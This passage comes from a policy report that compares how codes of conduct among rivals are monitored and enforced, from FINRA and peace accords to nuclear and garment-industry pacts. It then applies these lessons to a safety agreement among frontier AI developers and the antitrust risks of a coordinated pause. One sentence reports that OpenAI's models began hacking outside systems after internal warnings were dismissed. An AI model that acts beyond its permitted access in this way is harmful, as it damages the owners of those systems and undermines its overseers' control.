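Eric Smith, the owner of an advisory firm, went through the last of these stages in 2026. FINRA had banned him from the industry and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution, and the SEC had upheld both penalties. Smith argued that he was entitled to a jury trial, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this on procedural grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). The court also held that FINRA had power over Smith even though he had never registered with it, but left doubts about whether such cases should go before a jury (InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge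 FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)).

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the results for five years:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary cases | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits (millions) | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 |
| Restitution to customers (millions) | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
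| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA expelled 19 firms in five years, whereas the British drug industry's association had suspended only eight companies in 40. But FINRA has thousands of members, so it expels fewer than one in 800 a year. It barred far more individuals, 1,102 over the same five years. A broker who cheats a customer risks his livelihood, while his employer risks a fine. Even FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was only about 3 per cent of the company's revenue that year, and Robinhood went public the following month.

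Enforcement against large breaches has since weakened. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, close to the 2024 figure, but only ten were of $1 million or more, down from 15 the year before. Restitution fell by 35 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Owners of small firms have long complained that FINRA singles them out because they cannot afford to fight back (InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026)). In June 2026 FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement, which it had commissioned from a law professor and a former SEC commissioner. The review made 24 recommendations on matters such as due process, delays and demands for information (WilmerHale's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* (2026)). FINRA has not said that it will adopt all of them.

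### What happens to brokers who cheat

FINRA publishes each broker's record on a free website called BrokerCheck, including past employers, customer complaints and penalties. This lets outsiders measure misconduct, whereas INPO keeps its ratings secret.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, which covers every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a customer had won or settled a claim against him, a regulator had punished him, or his employer had dismissed him over an allegation. They found that:

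- about 7 per cent of advisers had such a record
- roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once
- advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again
- about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct
- 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that employed more people with records

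At some large firms more than 15 per cent of advisers had records of misconduct, and at others fewer than 1 per cent did. Misconduct was more common where customers were older or less educated, which suggests that some firms specialise in hiring advisers with such records and selling to people who are unlikely to look them up.

The 7 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of wrongdoing, because firms may settle weak complaints to save on legal fees and many victims never notice they were cheated. The figures on repeat offending are harder to dismiss. The names of the risky advisers came from FINRA's own website, so FINRA knew who they were, and it still let most of them keep working.

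Brokers' records have gaps because brokers can ask arbitrators to delete customers' complaints. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who got complaints deleted were more than three times as likely as the average broker to offend again. Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson (2022) showed in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* that some brokers who left FINRA with serious misconduct on their records went on working in other parts of finance, such as selling insurance under state regulators. Compulsory membership covers only the trade that the law defines, so it doesn't keep a bad broker out of other financial work.

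FINRA later tightened its rules. Since 2022 it has been able to require a firm with an unusually bad record to set money aside for future claims, and in 2023 it made complaints harder to delete.

None of these studies can show how brokers would behave without FINRA, because every firm has to belong to it. The best evidence that the supervisor matters comes from the regulation of investment advisers, whom FINRA does not oversee. After the financial crisis, Congress moved mid-sized advisers from the SEC to state regulators, which often had fewer resources. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found that customers' complaints about these advisers then rose by 30 to 40 per cent relative to complaints about larger advisers who stayed with the SEC.

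### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

American courts allow a private body to help enforce federal law only if a government agency keeps the final say. This requirement goes back to the 1930s cases that ended the industrial codes. It matters for FINRA because a firm that FINRA expels has no other such body to join.

Alpine Securities, a small broker in Salt Lake City, became the main test. FINRA filed a complaint against it in 2019. After 19 days of hearings, a panel found that Alpine had charged customers a monthly account fee of $5,000 and had taken over small holdings, worth up to $1,500 each, for a penny apiece (InvestmentNews' *Finra expels Alpine Securities*). In March 2022 the panel expelled the firm and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court, arguing that FINRA held government power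 without being accountable to the president.

In April 2023, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees. It began a faster proceeding that would have expelled the firm before the SEC could review the case. Alpine asked the courts to halt that proceeding.

On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington partly sided with Alpine. Judge Patricia Millett wrote for the majority that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in an expedited proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a broker barred from trading would go out of business before a later review could help it. The court let FINRA's proceedings continue in the meantime. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped them altogether, because FINRA investigates, prosecutes and makes the first ruling on firms that are legally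 required to join it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, FINRA filed a rule change so that the SEC would review such expulsions before they took effect (Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*). In the ordinary case, FINRA's appeal council had upheld the expulsion in March 2025, six years after the complaint, but cut the restitution to $802,678 (Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*). The council also put the expulsion on hold until the SEC had reviewed it.

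Alpine's wider argument failed in April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed its suit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims, AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported. She held that FINRA, as a private organisation, did not need leaders appointed by the president, and that the arrangement was lawful because the SEC could change any of FINRA's rules and reverse any of its penalties. Alpine would have to take the eighth claim, that it was entitled to a jury, straight to an appeals court because she had no jurisdiction over it.

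Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal. Critics reply to Howell that the SEC's control is weaker in practice than on paper. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer, told Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* that the SEC relies on the record FINRA compiled and allows fewer chances to present evidence than a court would, so its review is "symbolic at best". Kennedy represents brokers in such cases, but his point is fair, because whoever gathers the evidence strongly influences the verdict. Other challenges are still before the appeals courts. In one, the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, argued in July 2026 that FINRA's hearing officers hold office unlawfully (WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026)).

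Horse racing shows how little room American law leaves for a private regulator more independent of government than the stockbrokers' regulator. Congress created a private regulator for the sport in 2020. A federal appeals court struck down the law in November 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite the regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks.

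### What depends on the duty to join

Lawfare lists the main features of bodies like FINRA as compulsory membership, funding by the industry, and a government agency that can direct or veto what they do. An industry could pay for its own regulator without any new law. The other two features need one, and several of FINRA's powers depend on them:

| | FINRA, with the law behind it | A voluntary body |
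|---|---|---|
| **Joining and leaving** | A firm that leaves must stop dealing with the public | A company can refuse to join, or leave when a case goes badly |
| **Documents and testimony** | Refusing can end a career | A contract can require them, but a court would have to enforce it |
| **Fines** | A firm that does not pay can lose the right to trade | A contract can make a fine a debt, as the Bangladesh Accord did with arbitration awards |
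| **Bars on individuals** | Every firm that could hire the person must respect the bar | Members could agree not to hire someone, but might break competition law |
| **Appeals** | The SEC, then the courts | Arbitrators whom the members do not control |
| **Examinations and public records** | Regular visits, and BrokerCheck | The same, if the members agree |

Alpine's argument would not apply to a voluntary body, because such a body would get its power from its members' consent and not from Congress. It could therefore expel a member without asking an agency first. But the expelled member could carry on much as before, so expulsion would be a much weaker penalty.

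The NASD before 1983 was between the two. It could use trade discounts to attract firms only because the Maloney Act let members withhold them from outsiders. Competitors who agreed to charge outsiders more without such a law would risk an antitrust case like the one the Justice Department brought against Nasdaq's dealers.

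## What separated the codes that held from those that did not

FINRA has compulsory membership, its own examiners and a federal supervisor, so its record cannot show which of them makes brokers comply. Researchers who compare dozens of agreements can look at one feature at a time. Most have studied ceasefires and peace accords, because it is fairly easy to tell when fighting has resumed. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, cites a count of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, of which only 58 per cent ended the violence for at least five years.

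### Ceasefires and peace accords

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. She estimated the risk of fighting resuming at each point during a ceasefire, controlling for conditions that affect peace whatever the two sides sign, such as how decisively one had won, how costly the war had been and how evenly matched they were. Peace lasted longer where there was a demilitarised zone, an explicit guarantee from an outside power, a peacekeeping force or a joint commission to settle disputes. Agreements with more of these mechanisms also lasted longer. Neither limiting weapons nor pulling troops back from the ceasefire line made a detectable difference.

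In a 2010 study, Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun applied the same approach to 51 civil war agreements. They found that war was less likely to return where outsiders monitored the two sides, particularly where each side had to report its military strength and the outsiders could verify the report. This may explain why Fortna found no effect from limits on weapons, since a limit reassures a rival only if somebody checks it.

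Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty (2017) examined whether such clauses help parties carry out the rest of an accord. They used the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database that scores the implementation of each provision year by year, to study three safeguards in comprehensive accords negotiated between 1989 and 2012: a power-sharing government that lasts until the first elections, a procedure for resolving disputes, and verification. E-International Relations reports that the safeguards raised implementation by more than 47 per cent, but it gives one figure for all three, so the effect of verification alone is unclear. Parties that intend to keep an accord may also be more willing to accept verification.

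Better implementation seems to go with longer peace. *Liberal peace implementation and the durability of post-war peace* (Mac Ginty, Lee and Joshi, 2019) found that peace lasted longer in 34 accords where the parties carried out the liberal provisions. But the causation could run the other way, because parties drifting back to war stop implementing their accords.

Joshi later avoided some of these problems by comparing promises within a single accord. According to Stowe's *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*, he followed 578 commitments in Colombia's 2016 peace agreement from December 2016 to April 2023. Commitments with foreign support fared better, and deeper support helped more. All 578 had the same signatories, government and history, so differences between countries cannot explain the result. Foreign partners might still have chosen the easier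 commitments, although Joshi says they supported those most at risk. His institute also monitors the accord, which gives it an interest in finding that outside involvement works.

Joshi thinks partners help mainly by making failure embarrassing. Iván Duque won Colombia's presidency in 2018 by campaigning against the accord, and Joshi argues that foreign involvement stopped him from abandoning it.

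### Pledges before elections

*Electoral violence prevention* (Birch and Muchlinski, 2017) covers 99 national elections between 2003 and 2015 that received help from the United Nations Development Programme. The programme paid for training in 46 of them, for people such as police and election officials. It supported efforts to change attitudes in 26, including mediation, peace messages and codes of conduct.

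The efforts to change attitudes were associated with less violence by governments and their allies. Elections with these efforts scored 0.86 points lower on a four-point scale of state violence and had about 0.7 fewer violent attacks by the state over ten months. Training was associated with about 1.3 fewer attacks by non-state groups, but only in one of the two datasets. Weak evidence also suggested that efforts to change attitudes increased violence by non-state groups.

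Birch and Muchlinski suggest that a public pledge binds a government morally and makes the election less threatening to its opponents. That would fit Nigeria in 2015, when the sitting president had signed a pledge. But they counted codes of conduct together with mediation and peace messages, so we can't tell from their figures whether the codes themselves had any effect.

Case studies edited by Jonas Claes and summarised by the United States Institute of Peace compared elections in Bangladesh, Moldova, Honduras, Thailand and Malawi that had roughly equal risks of violence. Work with the police and electoral authorities was the most promising way to prevent violence, while peace messages had a small or unclear effect. A pledge therefore seems to be a poor substitute for an election that the losers can trust.

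### The cases side by side

The last column of the table is a matter of judgement because the codes have no common measure of success. It relies on deaths in South Africa, finished repairs in Bangladesh and toxic emissions in the chemical industry.

| Code | Who monitors | Who may complain | Who adjudicates | Sanction used | Backstop | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Africa, 1991 accord** | Peace committees and the Goldstone Commission | The parties, or anyone to the Goldstone Commission | Committee by consensus, then an arbitrator | None on a party | None over the parties | Partly: killings continued, but no main party walked out |
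| **South Africa, electoral code** | Electoral Commission | Parties and the commission | Electoral Court | Court action, but no large party deregistered | Constitutional Court | Mostly, among large parties |
| **India** | Election Commission | Parties and voters | Election Commission | Censure and short campaign bans | Supreme Court and police | Unevenly: opponents doubt that it restrains the prime minister |
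| **Nigeria** | Committee of elders | No procedure | Nobody | None | Ordinary courts and police | Mixed: nothing like 2011, but deaths in 2019 |
| **Northern Ireland, 1998 talks** | Two governments and their police | Anyone | The two governments | Exclusion for a few weeks | The same governments | Mostly: both excluded parties backed the settlement |
| **Northern Ireland, 2004–11** | Four independent commissioners | Regular reports, not complaints | Commissioners on facts, a minister on penalties | Cuts in party funding | Two governments | Well for the IRA, poorly for groups without political ambitions |
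| **INPO** | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Inspections, not complaints | INPO | Low ratings and letters to boards | NRC | Mostly, but it missed Davis-Besse |
| **Responsible Care before 2002** | Each company checks itself | Self-assessment only | Trade association | None | Regulators, for breaches of law | Poorly on pollution, perhaps better on accidents |
| **British drug code** | Rivals, health professionals and employees | Anyone | PMCPA panel, then Appeal Board | Charges, publicity, rare suspensions | MHRA | Well on public claims, less well on hidden promotion |
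| **Bangladesh Accord** | Independent chief inspector | Brands and unions, or workers to the inspector | Steering committee, then arbitrators | Factories cut off, two brands settled | Courts in the brands' home countries | Well, but a weaker rival pact repaired as much |
| **FINRA** | FINRA's examiners | Anyone | FINRA panels, then the SEC | Fines, bars and expulsions | SEC and courts | Mostly, but many offenders stay in the trade |

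### Monitors and judges

Codes did badly where members who gained from breaches controlled the monitor. Chemical companies graded themselves, and the NASD overlooked price-fixing by the dealers who dominated its committees. Peace accords can fail in the same way. *After the Agreement* (Verjee, 2020) compares the bodies that oversaw accords in Sierra Leone, Sudan, South Sudan and Aceh, Indonesia. Only Sierra Leone's lacked an independent chair. In 1999 the president gave the job to Johnny Paul Koroma, a former rebel leader who had fallen out with the main rebel force. A former commissioner told Verjee that Koroma did not take his colleagues' conclusions seriously and thought the institution was under his control. War had resumed by 2000. The commission was also short of money and staff, so a better chair might not have saved it.

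INPO is a demanding monitor even though it belongs to the companies it inspects. The difference from Nasdaq seems to be that an accident at one nuclear plant could close them all, so each utility loses if another cheats, whereas every Nasdaq dealer profited when the others kept prices high. An independent monitor also doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing. Responsible Care's outside auditors examined management systems, with no clear effect on emissions.

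Competitors cannot be relied on to accuse each other, even when the rules invite them to. British drug companies now rarely complain about each other, and in Bangladesh the unions brought both arbitrations while the brands on the committee sided with the accused. Desirée Nilsson's study of 83 peace agreements is consistent with this, since peace lasted longer where civil society groups took part in the talks or in carrying out the agreement. She did not separate those two roles.

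There is less evidence that separating fact-finding from punishment helps codes hold. In Northern Ireland, the separation helped the commissioners to be frank. Their findings did not automatically trigger penalties, so in 2010 they could blame the UVF's leaders for a murder while advising ministers not to impose sanctions. But India's Election Commission does both jobs and can ban a speaker within days. FINRA also investigates, prosecutes and makes the first ruling, but the SEC can correct its mistakes. An independent appeal may provide much of the benefit of a strict separation.

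Published rulings help when their readers can act on them. Unionists read the Northern Ireland reports and decided whether to share power with Sinn Féin. BrokerCheck is public too, but many brokers with bad records keep finding customers who do not look them up. INPO publishes no ratings, but the few people who see its findings understand them, and some can penalize a company for bad ones.

### Penalties, exits and the state

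Adjudicators hardly ever use their heaviest penalties on important members. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a company, and Responsible Care expelled no members in its first decade. Smaller penalties are easier to impose and can arrive in time to matter, as India's campaign bans do. By contrast, the Nkandla judgment came eight months after the election.

Small penalties also fail if the offender can absorb them. British drug companies repeatedly broke earlier undertakings, and Philadelphia Electric put up with bad ratings and a fine until the NRC closed its plant. Sinn Féin's exclusion was short, but it came when the other parties were about to settle Northern Ireland's future without it. A small sanction seems to work only if the offender believes a larger loss could follow.

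Offenders also need a reason to reform. Sinn Féin could return to the talks if the IRA kept its ceasefire, and Novo Nordisk regained its membership after three audits. Similarly, Aila Matanock examined 49 peace agreements that ended civil wars and found that peace lasted longer where the terms clearly allowed every side to field candidates in elections.

Letting offenders return without conditions is more dangerous, as the repeat offenders among American financial advisers show. A World Bank working paper on justice after conflicts reported some evidence that, among democracies, amnesties made renewed war more likely while reparations to victims made peace last longer. The results were preliminary and also covered wars that ended in military victory.

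Members stay in a code while a case goes against them if leaving would do them more harm. South African parties must accept the code to get on the ballot, and a broker who leaves FINRA must stop dealing with the public. Chemical companies, by contrast, could leave Responsible Care and keep selling the same products. Members can also have political reasons to stay. Nobody could compel the ANC, Inkatha or the government to stay in the 1991 accord, but all three did, probably because each wanted a say in the new constitution.

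Research on power-sharing supports the idea that rivals stay in an agreement when they have something to lose. Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell studied 38 civil war settlements and found that peace lasted longer where the sides shared control of the armed forces or of territory. Surprisingly, they found no such effect for seats in the central government. That weakens the claim that cabinet posts kept South Africa's losing parties peaceful, although one country can differ from the average.

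Most of the codes that changed a powerful member's behaviour had the backing of a state that was ready to act. INPO had the NRC behind it at Peach Bottom, and MK backed down while a court case was pending. But having a regulator is not enough. American chemical companies had regulators, yet nothing connected the industry's code to them, and the SEC supervised the NASD throughout the years of price-fixing. The state does not have to be the local one, since the Bangladesh Accord relied on courts in the brands' home countries.

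A state that is itself a rival can do more harm than good. South Africa's government had secretly funded Inkatha before both signed the accord, and India's governing party has a majority on the panel that chooses the election commissioners. In Northern Ireland, two governments with different sympathies had to agree, which gave each side some protection.

### Would the rivals have behaved anyway?

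Rivals may sign strong codes only when they already intend to keep them. Fortna considered this objection in *Scraps of Paper?* as the theory that agreements merely reflect how likely war was to resume anyway. Her controls for how the war ended and how destructive it was answer part of the objection, but no statistical control can measure how sincere the leaders were.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that fighting would resume after seven in ten bitter wars and three in ten mild ones. If strong agreements go only to the bitter wars and reduce the failures there to four in ten, a simple comparison shows a higher failure rate with strong agreements than without them, even though they prevented renewed fighting after three of every ten bitter wars. Fortna's *Peace Time* found that states do invest more in building peace where it is hardest to keep. Governments do not send peacekeepers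 at random either, so her *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* first studied where they go after civil wars. After allowing for the difficulty of each case, it found that they made an important contribution to keeping the peace.

Birch and Muchlinski tried to correct for selection in two steps. They estimated which elections attract United Nations help, finding that countries with weaker electoral authorities get more of it, and used that estimate to adjust their results. The adjustment assumes that a weak authority affects violence only by attracting help, which is doubtful because they themselves argue that a capable authority calms voters directly. They also allowed for earlier violence in the same country, which is probably the better safeguard.

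Barbara Walter re-examined the 17 civil wars with formal talks and found that the sides' compliance with their agreements tracked the arrival and departure of foreign troops. In an experiment during Nigeria's 2007 elections, Paul Collier and Pedro Vicente tested a campaign against violence that used town meetings, street theatre and leaflets. The campaign made voters less tolerant of violence and better able to resist intimidation. This is good evidence about persuading voters, but the experiment did not test a pact between candidates.

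A second objection is that people remember the successes. INPO is the subject of a book, whereas a code that collapsed within a month may have left no record. Studies that count every ceasefire or accord in a period largely avoid this problem, and they show that failure is common. But most of them count any return to war the same way, which can make failure look too complete. Mack reported that in 10 of the 11 peace agreements that collapsed between 1989 and 2004, the yearly death toll was lower after the fighting restarted than before the agreement. A failed agreement can still be followed by many fewer deaths, though exhausted armies might explain some of the drop.

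The hardest objection to answer is that a capable state may produce both a good code and good behaviour. Changes within one country help a little. Complaints about some American investment advisers rose after Congress moved them from the SEC to state regulators, but that is evidence about the supervisor's effect rather than a code's. To isolate a code's effect, researchers need to compare companies under the same regulators with and without the code. Among the codes in the table, Responsible Care offers the clearest such comparison, but it had no inspectors and never punished anyone. INPO and FINRA have both inspectors and penalties, but there are no outsiders to compare their members with.

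## Which features could work in an agreement among frontier AI developers

Frontier developers differ from the rivals in the earlier cases in five ways that affect which features could transfer. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a single defection could undo an agreement. A company that cheats may gain a lead that no later penalty can reverse. Outsiders see little of a model while its developer is training it or using it internally. Developers outside the agreement, including Chinese ones and those that publish their models' weights, would continue their work. AI also advances faster than most adjudicators can decide cases. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. The British drug code's authority takes about a year to decide a case,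 during which that length would grow eightfold.

### Who would raise the alarm

Competitors could police one another's public claims and released models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models in 2025. They tested only models already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. Drug companies and clothing brands were reluctant to accuse one another, and AI developers would probably be even more reluctant, because in a group of six the accuser has to face the accused at every meeting and may have taken the same shortcut. An agreement should allow complaints from competitors but not depend on them.

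Staff are a better source because they see the training, just as the engineers on shift at Peach Bottom saw the operators sleeping. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If employees had a right to take such warnings to an outside monitor, someone with no product to release would hear them. To protect employees who use that right, the agreement would need to keep their identities secret, ban retaliation, and waive any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from talking to the monitor.

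The right of outsiders to bring a case, which worked in Bangladesh, is harder to copy. The unions there had members, lawyers and long relationships with the brands, and AI users have no similar organisation. Campaign groups could partly take on this role, but developers would object that some of them want to stop AI development. It would be simpler to let the monitor act without waiting for a complaint, as Northern Ireland's commissioners did.

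### A monitor inside the company

Inside access is the feature that transfers best to AI developers, because it directly addresses the secrecy of training. It also lets a pact work with smaller penalties. In the earlier model, raising an impatient company's chance of getting caught from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the necessary fine from about 8.3 to about 2.4.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) noted that outside testers generally got access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An agreement among developers should guarantee testers access by contract for several years and forbid a company to end it while a case is open. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the nearest existing example of this arrangement.

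Two other problems have no parallel in the earlier cases. First, a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the same article. The monitor could reduce that danger by sending a separate team to work on each company's premises and take away only its findings. Second, most people who can test frontier models already work for the companies. INPO borrowed inspectors from its members, but utilities had few secrets to protect from one another. An evaluator on loan from a rival AI developer could take home a training method. Evaluators would therefore need to be permanent staff of the monitor, with a waiting period before they could join a competitor.

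### An adjudicator that can rule in days

No signatory should be able to choose the adjudicator alone. The South African and Bangladeshi pacts both left the choice to someone neutral when the parties could not agree. Developers could agree on a standing list of arbitrators in advance and have an outside institution pick from it when a dispute arises.

The old procedures are too slow, since both Bangladesh arbitrations took more than a year. The arbitration rules of the International Chamber of Commerce offer a faster one, in which a party can ask for an emergency arbitrator. The Chamber normally appoints the arbitrator within two days, and the arbitrator normally rules within 15 days of receiving the file.

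An arbitrator can rule within days only if the question is narrow. The Council on Foreign Relations article pointed out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so an arbitrator who had to decide that quickly whether a model was too dangerous would often be wrong. Frequent wrongful findings would destroy the incentive to comply. An arbitrator can much more reliably decide whether a company ran a listed test before a certain date. The agreement also needs careful definitions, because Google's dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on whether an "experimental" model counted as released.

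### Penalties that arrive in time

Expulsion from a voluntary agreement would do a developer little harm and would leave the agreement with fewer members. Ordinary fines, such as the charges that the British drug code imposes, would also be too small to matter. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Money could still play a part if each signatory deposited a large sum with a third party, which would release part of it when an arbitrator found a breach. The unions in Bangladesh asked for a similar account for repair money.

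The most useful penalty would remove the head start a company gained by skipping a commitment. The company would have to halt the work until it had done what it skipped, and then delay the release. India's campaign bans work similarly, by taking campaigning time away from a politician during the contest. Smaller breaches could lead to a published correction, and a company that had lost its standing could regain it after clean audits, as Novo Nordisk did. Only the halt would matter to a company that expects one model to decide the race. But agreements among rivals to halt work or delay a product also face the most suspicion under American competition law.

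### Insurers, customers and suppliers

Insurers are unlikely to enforce much unless a law makes insurance compulsory. AI developers, unlike nuclear plants, can operate without it, so a developer that disliked its insurer's conditions could drop its cover.

Large customers could write the code into their contracts and cancel after a finding of breach. But they also want the best model, and they may benefit when a developer skips a test, until something goes wrong. Governments have the strongest reason to insist on compliance, since they buy the models and would also suffer from a disaster.

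Suppliers of chips and computing power can know about a company's large training runs when no other outsider does, because such runs need a great many chips for weeks. But their motives are mixed. Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, earns more when developers train more. Google makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested in leading developers. A joint refusal to supply a company would also be a boycott, which carries its own legal risks. Suppliers would be more useful for providing evidence. If they gave the monitor regular records of large jobs, it could check for the hidden second model that an evaluator in one building would miss. For companies that own their data centres, the monitor would need to read the meters itself.

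### What to publish

Northern Ireland's monitors published their findings but kept their sources secret, and the same approach suits an agreement among AI developers. A published finding should name the company, the rule it broke, the date and the remedy, while the training method and any dangerous details stay confidential.

Some findings will be harder to publish than a robbery or a missing fire door. A test may show that a model can help build a weapon, and an adversary would learn what to look for from a full report. The monitor could give the details to the government and publish only whether the company had met the rule.

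The rules themselves should always be public, because a company cannot show that it has complied with rules that others have not seen. In August 2026 the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the government had not published it.

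### Developers who do not sign

In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said a pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

A code's penalties don't apply to companies that never joined it, so an agreement must limit what its members lose to outsiders. It could keep any halt shorter than the signatories' lead over outsiders. It could also include an escape clause that a company may use only if an arbitrator agrees that an outsider has caught up. A company could then respond to a real threat but could not use an invented one as an excuse. Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory in effect decided for itself when an exception was justified.

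To include developers of open-weight models, a code would have to apply its rules before release, because published weights cannot be recalled. The Bangladesh pact grew because the largest buyers signed first and the rest followed. Chinese AI developers may not follow American ones in the same way, since they answer to a different government and may see an American-led pact as an attempt to hold them back. Only governments can offer them much in return for joining.

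### Why American law may treat a pause as a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Developers that agree to stop training models are, at least in form, agreeing to limit output.

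The most detailed plan for a coordinated pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the capability while developers put safeguards in place.
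5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each:

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
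| **Mutual auditor** | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells every developer to pause when one fails | Lower than for a direct contract, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Defending an agreement on safety grounds might not work under antitrust law. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. A court that read the case strictly could refuse to weigh safety against lost competition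 even under the rule of reason.

Developers could reply that the engineers' clients were able to judge whether a cheap bid was worth the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from its maker. Courts have also declined to apply the *per se* rule to arrangements they had little experience of, and Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the case for similar treatment. These arguments may be good, but a company could make them only after being sued, when it would face years in court and risk damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a friendly administration in Washington could not guarantee protection from lawsuits.

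The features that would keep companies to a pact also make it legally riskier to sign, because anyone who sues under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that the companies had an agreement. A written commitment is proof of one, a duty to notify rivals is evidence of coordination, and penalties are evidence that the promise was binding. No company's duties under the White House Accord depend on what the others do, which makes the accord much safer legally but also weak.

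### The first lawsuit

The legal risk of such an agreement became concrete on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company was then called, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

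The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with it the same day. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint includes both statements.

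The case looks weak so far. Executives who publicly favor a slowdown have not necessarily promised one another to slow down, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone does not prove a conspiracy. But the suit will make lawyers more cautious about a pact with real commitments, which would give plaintiffs the evidence they now lack. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

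### Ways around the problem

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and other lawyers have proposed several remedies:

- **Amend the research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research projects the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions linked to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review.
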